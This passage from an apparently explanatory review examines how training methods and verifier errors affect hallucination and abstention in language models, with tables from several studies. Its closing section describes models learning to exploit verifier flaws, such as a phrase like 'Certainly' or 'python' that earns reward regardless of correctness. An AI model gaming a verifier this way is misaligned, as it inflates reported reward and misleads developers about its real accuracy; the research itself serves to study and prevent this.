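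Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to interference between similar facts. To test this, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. In a test with 10,000 places that added two intermediate kinds of name, the loss grew as the names became more like real ones, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The researchers argue that a general habit of guessing would have done equal damage in every case.

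The tested remedy, self-distillation, penalizes the model for drifting from a copy saved after one pass through the known facts. It cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalizing changes in the weights themselves helped much less. GRPO's drift penalty works on the same principle as self-distillation.

This is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it does not rule out learned guessing. The test questions covered only facts that the model had known reliably, so they did not test how it handles questions it had never been able to answer. A model might also learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name but not about random identifiers.

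An experiment by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) suggests the habit is real. They split training replies into individual claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could recall each one. Then they fine-tuned it on replies to the same prompts, varying the share of claims it could recall. Every version of the data had 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary replies. The table shows how the trained models did when writing 500 biographies.

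| Known claims in the training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one with no unknown claims in its targets refused often. Forgetting alone would not explain this difference. A half-cleaned data set was hardly better than one with no known claims, at least on this test. Although the cautious model improved, it gave far fewer true claims. The replies in the three data sets also differed somewhat in length, which the researchers could not control.

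Becker and colleagues also found that a model's own replies can be worse targets than human-written ones if they are not checked. On WildHalu, a test of descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects, 73.0% of claims were supported after training on unchecked replies from the base model, compared with 76.6% after training on the original human-written targets. When they checked the claims in the replies against Wikipedia and removed unsupported ones before training, the share rose to 80.1%. False claims can also be familiar to a model, so rejection sampling depends on the verifier to remove them.

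### A comparison on the same questions

Wei and colleagues compared the update methods on CRAG with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For R-Tuning, they used the 256-reply probe to decide which questions to relabel. For rejection sampling, they drew 64 replies per question and kept one whose reasoning ended in the right answer, or in "I don't know" if the question was outside the model's knowledge. The table gives percentages of all questions, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

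| Method | With documents: wrong / right / abstained | From memory: wrong / right / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 43.5 / 48.8 / 7.7 | 44.5 / 40.1 / 15.4 |
| SFT on reference answers | 49.3 / 50.7 / 0 | 71.1 / 28.9 / 0 |
| Rejection sampling | 48.8 / 45.1 / 6.1 | 48.1 / 40.4 / 11.5 |
| R-Tuning | 33.1 / 48.4 / 18.5 | 39.5 / 25.8 / 34.7 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 39.5 / 60.3 / 0.2 | 57.2 / 42.8 / 0 |
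| GRPO, three-way reward | 19.4 / 56.6 / 24.0 | 16.3 / 38.7 / 45.0 |

SFT from memory did the most damage. It eliminated abstention and reduced correct answers by 11 per 100 questions. Part of that reduction may have occurred because SFT trained the model to output only the answer, whereas the prompted model reasoned first. Training lasted only one pass through the data, which was too short for unknown facts to do much harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. But their model always answered, so they could observe only a loss of known facts, not a loss of abstention. Early stopping may prevent the loss of known facts without preserving abstention.

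R-Tuning produced fewer wrong answers than GRPO with a binary reward in both settings, although it is only SFT with edited labels. What the training rewards can therefore matter more for hallucination than the algorithm. When the model was given documents, R-Tuning removed 10 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost almost no right ones. When the model answered from memory, R-Tuning removed 5 wrong answers but lost 14 right ones, so the model often abstained on questions it could have answered.

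The binary reward gave the highest accuracy. When the model answered from memory, however, training with this reward led to 15.4 fewer abstentions per 100 questions, with 2.7 more right answers and 12.7 more wrong ones. The three-way reward was the only method that cut wrong answers by more than half in either setting. In the setting with documents, Wei and colleagues also looked at a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of them, while those trained by SFT or with a binary reward were wrong on nearly all.

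### Why fresh samples matter

DPO normally uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Wei and colleagues ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions outside the model's knowledge, and a right answer above a wrong one for the rest. They also tried iterative DPO, which builds new pairs from the latest model after each round. These are the results on CRAG with documents.

| Method | Wrong | Right |
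|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 50.5% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 40.9% | 53.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 39.8% | 56.1% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 29.5% | 57.5% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 33.9% | 52.9% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 19.4% | 56.6% |

A single round of DPO gave the same rate of wrong answers as prompting. Renewing the preference pairs helped through the third round, when the model gave slightly more right answers than with GRPO. The fourth round undid part of the gain, so a developer who uses iterative DPO has to test the model on separate questions after every round and keep the best version.

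Freshness alone may not explain the remaining gap between 29.5% and 19.4%. The preference pairs never compared an abstention with a wrong answer on questions the model could sometimes answer, whereas the three-way reward makes that comparison whenever both appear in a group. Giving both methods the same comparisons would separate the two causes.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* provides cleaner evidence because it held the data and settings fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on rare facts, then tested it on questions about common facts of other types, all of which it had failed to answer before training.

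| Training method | Source of the training text | Test questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | Starting model | 2.40% |
| Rejection sampling, repeated | Current model, every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, offline | Starting model | 3.37% |
| GRPO, refreshed | Latest model, once per pass | 7.69% |
| GRPO, online | Current model, before every update | 10.1% |

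With both algorithms, most of the gain came from generating new samples during training, because these can contain right answers that earlier samples missed. Suppose a model recalls a fact once in a hundred attempts. Eight replies have about an 8% chance of containing the right answer, and if they miss it, a fixed collection will never include it. If training on other questions raises the recall rate to one in ten, eight new replies have a 57% chance of containing the right answer, which the verifier can then reinforce. New samples also expose errors that the model has only recently begun to make.

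Researchers disagree about whether training also needs the wrong replies. In the table above, repeated rejection sampling, which discards them, did about as well as online GRPO. (The percentages fit a test of 208 questions, which would make the difference a single question.) But *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference on Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 30.2% correctly before training, 36.7% after repeated rejection sampling and 46.4% after GRPO. SFT and DPO left it at about 30%. The two studies used different models, test questions and schedules for renewing samples, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Neither study rewarded abstention. Wrong replies have a further use in reducing hallucination, because "I don't know" can be scored above them only if training includes them.

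### New facts or better recall

A model that gives more right answers after training may have learned new facts or become better at recalling facts it already had. Reinforcement learning can teach a model new facts from the training questions, because a lucky guess that is accepted as correct becomes more probable. Yang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by removing every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. They also told the models to answer without reasoning. Accuracy still rose by about ten points on average across three models and three question sets, so the gain must reflect better recall.

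They sampled 128 replies to each question before training, then measured how often training corrected the model's most probable answer when it had been wrong. Training corrected about 52% of these answers when 9 to 16 of the 128 replies were right, and 6–13% when none was. The trained model needed only one or two attempts to match what the untrained model achieved in 16 or 32, but with 256 attempts the two models performed similarly. Training mostly turned right answers that the model had rarely given into its usual replies. A majority vote among 32 replies from the untrained model gave only marginal gains, so training did more than strengthen the most common answer.

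The experiment on common facts supports the same conclusion, because the model trained only on rare facts of other types. The researchers also compared the internal activations of ordinary and reasoning models. The activations were similar for statements of fact but differed for the matching questions, as one would expect if training changed how models search for facts but not the facts they store. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison used released models that differed in more than reinforcement learning. Reasoning can also improve recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models that had to answer without reasoning did 6.9% worse on average.

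No method in Yang and colleagues' study improved recall much on SimpleQA, where the three models started at 4–5%, and GRPO slightly lowered the scores of two of them. When a model almost never produces the right answer, it can avoid wrong answers mainly by abstaining.

Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equally large sets of easy, intermediate and very hard questions. Training on only the very hard questions, which had no right answer in 128 attempts, achieved 83% of the gain from training on the full set, compared with 70% for intermediate questions and 31% for easy ones. Some right answers appeared later in training, and GRPO then reinforced them. R-Tuning would label most of these very hard questions "I don't know", which would prevent wrong answers now but give up much of the potential improvement in recall.

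### Costs, and when a cheaper method is enough

SFT on reference answers takes the fewest resources, since it needs only the answer key and one or two passes over short texts. If a developer wants targets that match the model's knowledge, sampling replies becomes the most resource-intensive step. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 replies per example, more than 15 million in total, to categorize their facts. Becker and colleagues sampled ten answers for every claim and used a second model to write the questions and judge the answers. They consider their method too resource-intensive for large training sets.

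Online training can require fewer samples than probing the model beforehand. For 10,000 questions, a probe that samples 256 replies per question produces 2.56 million replies, while three passes of GRPO with groups of eight produce 240,000. But the whole probe can run at once before training, and the developer can reuse its verdicts with several relabeling rules. GRPO has to alternate between sampling, checking and updating, and it trains on wrong replies as well as right ones. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer requires another complete run. Wei and colleagues trained their models on eight Nvidia H100 processors with 80 GB of memory each, which is modest for a company but expensive for a small research group that has to try many settings.

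R-Tuning is a reasonable first choice when documents usually contain the answer and a moderate reduction in errors is enough. Rejection sampling is less predictable. With documents, it cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers on CRAG from 38.4% to 31.4% and raised right answers from 49.0% to 54.0%, but it gave Llama more wrong answers and fewer right ones (see the table above).

For longer texts, careful SFT can compete with more elaborate training. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the open model OLMo 3 7B on known claims only. On WildHalu, 82.7% of their model's claims were supported, compared with 78.5% for the official version, which had gone through SFT, DPO and RLVR. On biographies, the official version did better, with 51.8% of claims supported compared with 47.3%. The two versions were trained on different data, so this is not a direct test of the algorithms.

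A developer can also use a method that takes less compute to prepare for one that takes more. Jha and colleagues, for example, used SFT to supply the abstentions that reinforcement learning needed.

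## How random verifier errors change what the model learns

Under a three-way reward, a verifier's random mistakes change how confident the model must be for answering to earn more expected reward than refusing. False negatives raise this threshold, so the model learns to refuse questions it could answer, while false positives lower it and lead the model to guess. Under a binary reward, random mistakes mostly slow learning.

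### How errors move the answer threshold

Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the reply is right or wrong. The verifier accepts a right reply with probability 1 − ρ− and a wrong one with probability ρ+. An answer that is right with probability q then passes with probability

$$q(1-\rho^-) + (1-q)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jq$$

The model earns +1 if the answer passes and −λ if it fails. Answering therefore beats abstaining when the chance of passing is above t = λ/(1+λ), which is the answer threshold with a perfect verifier. If J is positive, solving for q gives the threshold that the model actually faces:

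$$q > \frac{t-\rho^+}{J}$$

Here are some cases for λ = 1, where the intended threshold is 50%.

| Right replies rejected (ρ−) | Wrong replies accepted (ρ+) | J | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 15% | 3% | 0.82 | 57% |
| 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 83% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 0.50 or less | Answering never beats abstaining |
| 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 50% |

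If the verifier rejects half of all correct replies, even an answer given with full confidence passes only half the time, so its average reward is no higher than that of "I don't know". Equal error rates cancel out at a 50% threshold, as the last row shows, but not at other thresholds.

J alone does not show which way the threshold moves, as the error rates from Feng and colleagues' audit of factual verifiers illustrate. Putting those rates into the formula gives these thresholds.

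| Verifier | J | Threshold if 50% is intended | Threshold if 75% is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.17 | Never answer | Never answer |
| Reply contains a reference answer | 0.66 | 67% | Never answer |
| BEM | 0.45 | 23% | 79% |
| PEDANTS | 0.52 | 35% | 83% |
| Language model, right-or-wrong verdict | 0.78 | 61% | 93% |
| FactForm | 0.85 | 51% | 80% |

If a developer wants the model to answer only when it is at least 50% sure, replacing the containment rule with BEM would change it from overcautious to answering when it is as little as 23% sure.

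Harsh penalties make false negatives more harmful. With the worked audit's error rates of 15% for false negatives and 3% for false positives, no answer passes more than 85% of the time, so under a penalty of 9, meant to produce a 90% threshold, the model does best by always abstaining. The developer can compensate with a smaller penalty, choosing λ so that λ/(1+λ) equals ρ+ + Jt*, where t* is the actual threshold wanted. For this verifier, a true 50% threshold needs a penalty of 0.79 instead of 1, and a true 90% threshold needs 3.3 instead of 9. This calculation requires estimates of both error rates, which a hand audit can provide.

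All these thresholds are calculated assuming that training maximizes the average reward, the model estimates q well, the verifier recognizes every abstention, and the verifier's error rates are the same for every question. The last assumption often fails, because a rule that rejects one right reply to a question tends to reject the others too. Suppose a rule rejects every right reply to 40% of the questions and none to the rest. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, its best policy is still to answer only when it is more than 83% sure. If it can, perhaps because the questions in the first group all ask for names with several spellings, it should abstain on those questions and keep a 50% threshold for the others.

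### What happens inside a group

GRPO does not maximize the average reward exactly, but false negatives push it in the same direction. In a made-up example with λ = 1, the model gives eight replies to one question: five right answers in full sentences, two wrong answers and one abstention. Exact matching rejects all seven answers.

| Reply | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with exact matching |
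|---|---|---|
| Right (5) | +0.73 | −0.38 |
| Abstention (1) | −0.44 | +2.65 |
| Wrong (2) | −1.60 | −0.38 |

With correct verdicts, the update would have made the model more likely to answer this question, which it usually gets right. With exact matching, the update discourages right and wrong answers equally and strongly reinforces the one abstention. Under a binary reward, the same mistakes would have caused no update, because all eight replies would have earned 0.

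### Misread abstentions

The verifier can also mistake answers for abstentions or abstentions for answers, and each error moves the threshold in a predictable direction. These figures assume λ = 1 and no other errors.

| Mistake | Frequency | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grades an abstention as wrong | Half of abstentions | 25% |
| Grades an abstention as wrong | All abstentions | 0% |
| Grades a wrong answer as an abstention | 20% of wrong answers | 44% |
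| Grades a right answer as an abstention | 20% of right answers | 56% |

A verifier that marks every abstention as wrong turns the three-way reward back into a binary one, so the model does best by always guessing. This can happen by accident if the verifier looks only for the exact phrase "I don't know" and the model writes "I'm not sure".

The hand audit described earlier contained all these errors. On average, its right replies would earn 0.74, its wrong ones −0.87 and its abstentions −0.04, which puts the threshold at 52%. The simpler calculation from the two error rates alone gave a higher figure, 57%, mostly because it applied the full penalty to answers that the verifier had graded as abstentions.

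An experiment by Wei and colleagues approximates the effect of misread abstentions. If an abstention earns 0 when read correctly and −1 when graded as wrong, a verifier that misreads half of all abstentions gives them an average reward of −0.5. Wei and colleagues trained a model with a fixed abstention reward of −0.5. It gave more wrong answers than a model trained with an abstention reward of 0, and it abstained on 15.4% of questions instead of 24.0%. Real misreadings would add noise because the reward would vary between abstentions, but the change is in the direction the formula predicts.

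### When a rule replaced the model grader

Wei and colleagues also came closest to testing the false-negative prediction on factual questions. They repeated their CRAG training with documents, using a simple rule instead of a model grader to compute the rewards. Hallucination fell from 19.4% to 3.6%, but their truthfulness score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, also fell, from 37.2 to −3.6. The model therefore gave almost no right answers.

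| Verifier used in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Rule | About 0% | 3.6% | About 96% |

The untrained model had answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, so training with the rule removed nearly all of its ability to answer them correctly. The trained model's hallucination rate of 3.6% was still the lowest of any run reported on this benchmark, so a developer who compared only hallucination rates would have chosen it.

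The threshold calculation may explain this result. Wei and colleagues' reward puts the intended threshold at 50%, so constant abstention would have been optimal if the rule rejected at least half of all right replies and accepted few wrong ones. That rejection rate is plausible, since exact matching rejected 42% and 82% of right answers in Feng and colleagues' two samples. Some CRAG reference answers are also whole sentences, such as the one about Lizzo's Grammy nominations, and a short reply is unlikely to match their wording. But Wei and colleagues do not report the rule's error rates, so nobody can check the calculation against the result.

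The abstention trap may have contributed. When a rule rejects many right replies, more groups contain only rejected answers and abstentions, and each of those groups makes abstention more likely. The model could have collapsed this way even if the rule rejected fewer than half of its right replies. The trap can't fully explain the collapse, because the same reward with a model grader produced only 24% abstention.

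The model grader used by Wei and colleagues returns only 1 or 0, so its advantage over a rule seems unlikely to come mainly from capturing finer degrees of partial correctness, as they claim it does. The more likely reason is that it makes fewer mistakes. A direct test would inject false negatives at known rates into a three-way loop and check whether abstention follows the formula.

### What J predicts under a binary reward

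A binary reward has an intended threshold of 0%, and random errors cannot push it above that. They do affect how fast right answers replace wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out this effect for GRPO. In their simplest model, every reply is either right or wrong, and p is the probability of a wrong one. The average advantage of a right reply exceeds that of a wrong reply by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With learning rate η, p then changes over time according to

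$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong replies become rarer if J is above 0 and come to dominate if J is below 0. If J is 0, there is no systematic learning.

For a verifier with error rates of 15% and 3% and a model that is right half the time, J/σ is about 1.65, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so learning is about 17% slower at that point. Under the same equation, learning is also slow when p is close to 0 or 1.

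Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They flipped verdicts at random and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
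| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 matches the theory well. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer programs that exceeded the length limit and automatically scored 0, which would have lowered the real J.

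False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The researchers link this to their prediction for late training, but that prediction implies the opposite, since the remaining wrong replies should disappear faster without false negatives. The advantage gap at the start of training, J/σ, fits the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, it is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because rewards vary little when the verifier accepts almost no replies. The difference is smaller in real groups of eight, since many groups contain no accepted reply when there are only false negatives. But if all problems are equally hard, training still pushes the model more strongly toward correct replies with only false negatives than with only false positives.

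The title's claim is that noise changes the rate of learning but not the final outcome, so a noisy run should eventually catch up with a clean one. The experiment could not test this because it lasted only two passes through the data. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it with two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, adding compute by sampling more replies per question. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted even with much more compute.

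The theory itself predicts a gap that longer training would not close if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as GRPO often does. Learning then stops where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the starting model. When the penalty is strong, the total improvement is roughly proportional to J.

J compares right replies with wrong ones and leaves out abstentions. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. With a binary reward and a perfect verifier, all eight earn 0 and the group doesn't change the model. If the verifier accepts one of the wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer in about 17% of such groups. False positives therefore train the model to guess under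 a binary reward too, even on questions it never answers correctly.

### Why the noise experiments seem to disagree

Some studies conclude that this kind of training tolerates a lot of verifier error, and others conclude that errors are destructive, but the studies did not all introduce the same errors.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for all replies to some mathematics questions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems and compared reversing the verdicts for a whole group of replies with reversing the verdicts for individual replies. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reversed the reward for each reply independently. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) left the verifier unchanged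 and put wrong answers in the answer key.

The table gives the loss compared with clean training. Gupta and Joshi report the figures for Lv and colleagues and *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

| Study | Error introduced | J | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of groups reversed | 0.8 | 0.9 |
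| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups reversed | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 40% of groups reversed | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of replies reversed | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO*, several models | Individual rewards flipped | Varied | 0.2 to 30.7 |
| Zhu and Kang, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10% of reference answers wrong | n/a | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All reference answers wrong | n/a | 9.8 |

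The rows come from different tasks and scores, so small differences between studies mean little. The comparison between groups and individual replies comes from a single study. Plesner and colleagues show why it matters whether errors affect whole groups or individual replies. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is still 80% of the clean one, and the other 90% of groups are unaffected. Reversing individual replies with the same probability gives the same J but damages many more groups. With 16 replies per question, as in this study, only about 19% of groups would have no errors. In the rest, a wrong reply may receive the same reward as the right ones, or a right reply the same reward as the wrong ones.

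These results are rather uncertain. The comparison with individual replies used only two runs, and all the runs used the same 90 validation problems. With 20% of groups reversed, the average of two late evaluations was within a point of the clean result, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In a smaller test on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% with 30% of groups reversed. This test is closer to factual question answering, but each figure is the best score from a single run.

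Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, again for whole groups. This design could not show which kind of error does more harm, because accepting or rejecting a whole group gives every reply the same reward and so causes no update. With a three-way reward, rejecting every answer in a group favors the abstentions, while accepting every answer penalizes them. The tolerance for group errors in these experiments may therefore not hold for training that rewards abstention.

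The training setup and the model also affect how much verifier errors hurt. *Noise-corrected GRPO* trained for a fixed number of passes with a drift penalty and without the usual clipping of probability ratios. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring the clipping in a short test improved the noisy result by about 6 points, so the largest losses may be partly due to the setup. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

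Verifier errors may harm Qwen models unusually little on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so these tolerance levels may not hold in general.

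### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer causes a different kind of error because it affects every check of a reply to that question. Every right reply fails, so ρ− is 100%. If a share m of the wrong replies match the wrong reference and pass, J for that question is −m, even if J over the whole answer key is close to 1.

The effect of a wrong answer key depends on whether the model ever gives the recorded wrong answer. Suppose the key listed Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace as New York. Of the eight replies in the first example, the three that said "New York" would each get an advantage of +1.29, and the others, including the two that correctly said "Paris", would each get −0.77, so the model would learn the falsehood. If the key instead listed Chicago, which none of the replies named, a binary reward would cause no update. A three-way reward would penalize all the answers equally and,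 if any replies abstained, would train the model to refuse the question.

Zhu and Kang tested the more dangerous case by using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers as reference answers. After removing the 16.4% that turned out to be right, they had 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong reference answers. A model trained only on these scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition benchmarks than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

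During training with the wrong key, however, the model's average reward was about two and a half times as high as with the correct key, because the model already tended to give the answers that the wrong key rewarded. It also varied its replies less. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. When they allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

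So a high training reward is no evidence that the key is correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in programming tests that accepted some faulty programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. The faults did not grow during training, which is what the theory predicts when J is positive.

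Using random integers as the reference answers did more damage than using the model's own mistakes, lowering accuracy to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below its level before training. J would be slightly negative here too, so this collapse is consistent with the theory. The theory would also predict a collapse when the model's own mistakes are the reference answers, but that model did slightly better on single attempts than before training. This is probably because it learned the answer format, since the format reward alone produced a similar result.

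The damage also appears with ordinary human errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples rather than the corrected set.

Carefully built answer keys for factual questions have far fewer errors, around 2 to 3%, and in mathematics even a 10% error rate lowered scores by only 1.5 points on average. The average can hide harm to individual facts, though. If a false date appears on many websites, the model has probably read it in pretraining, and the person writing the key may have copied it from one of them. Training would then reinforce a falsehood that the model already tends to produce.

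Gupta and Joshi reconcile the conflicting studies in much the same way. Random flips mostly slow learning because right replies still earn more on average. Wrong reference answers reward wrong replies to particular questions, and extra training on those questions increases the harm. The next section covers errors that the model can learn to trigger on any question, which are more dangerous still.

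### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, the training algorithm can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two ways to do this. The first, called backward correction, replaces the observed reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

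$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^+}{J}$$

If the verifier rejects 15% of right replies and accepts 3% of wrong ones, an accepted reply gets a reward of 1.18 and a rejected one gets −0.04. A right reply then averages 0.85 × 1.18 − 0.15 × 0.04 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0, just as with a perfect verifier. But dividing by J also magnifies the noise. At J = 0.2, the rewards for accepted and rejected replies differ by 5 instead of 1, so a single verifier mistake can have a large effect.

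The correction has to be applied after GRPO computes its advantages, because computing them cancels any shift or rescaling of a two-level reward, including this correction.

The second method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, ρ−. It gives each accepted reply a weight of ρ− and each rejected reply a weight of −(1 − ρ−), which are +0.15 and −0.85 in the same example. Right replies then average 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0, and wrong ones average −0.82, which is −J. Right replies therefore still average higher than wrong ones, and the false-positive rate affects only the size of the gap. Developers can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small verifier model.

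Gupta and Joshi summarize results from methods that correct for verifier errors. When Cai and colleagues introduced false negatives that depended on the format of the answer, forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over an ordinary rule was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In the same study, uncorrected noise also harmed abilities outside the training task, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated error rates for learned reward models from a labeled sample and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

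Both methods fail when the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true error rates for a key in which half the answers were wrong. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms gained more than 2 points over ordinary GRPO on every benchmark, and all of them were 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on the correct key. On the database questions, forward correction left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected examples. A single pair of error rates describes the average question, but the problem is in particular questions where J is negative. Weakening or strengthening all updates together cannot reverse the ones that point the wrong way, so the developer has to find and correct the wrong reference answers.

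These corrections were designed for rewards with two levels. In a three-way loop, the same algebra gives the adjusted penalty described earlier. For a 50% threshold and error rates of 15% and 3%, an accepted answer should receive about 1.37, a rejected one −1.07 and an abstention 0. The ratio of penalty to reward is again 0.79. Ordinary GRPO would not cancel this adjustment in groups that contain all three verdicts, because the reward for abstaining stays fixed while the other two change. In groups with only two verdicts, the adjustment has no effect, and if the verifier has rejected every right answer in a group, that group still pushes the model toward abstention. If false negatives are common, improving the verifier is therefore safer than reducing the penalty.

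## Verifier errors the model can learn to exploit

Some verifiers accept wrong replies because of a feature the model can learn to produce, such as an opening word or a list of guesses. Training makes that feature more common, so the verifier's error rate rises during the run even though the verifier stays the same. Random false positives don't have this effect because they favor no particular kind of wrong reply.

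### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose one hypothetical verifier accepts 3% of wrong replies at random, and another accepts a wrong reply only if it contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of the model's wrong replies. In a hand audit of 200 wrong replies, the first would accept about six and the second about two, so the second would look better.

The second verifier is worse for training because it always rewards the same phrase, while the first rewards a different kind of wrong reply each time. Training reinforces the wrong replies that either verifier accepts. If each round of training doubled the odds of the phrase, its share of replies would grow from 1% to 56% in seven rounds and 91% in ten. Once every reply contains the phrase, the verifier accepts them all, so J is 0 and no group causes an update.

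With a three-way reward, this kind of error also removes the incentive to abstain. A reply with the phrase earns +1 whether or not the model knows the answer, and "I don't know" never earns more, so training would produce a model that answers every question instead of one that guesses less.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error systematic rather than random if its probability depends on the question or the content of the reply, and not only on whether the reply is correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes it. Errors that the model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse learning, even if they are rare at first, while systematic errors that it cannot trigger do limited or gradual damage. The clearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who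 varied the error and kept the rest of the training the same.

### Decimal sums with a faulty verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, two small open models, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add errors to the verifier and still measure true accuracy. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new questions four times each. The table shows the percentage of right answers on 500 separate questions.

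| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong replies at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right replies at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right replies that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
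| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

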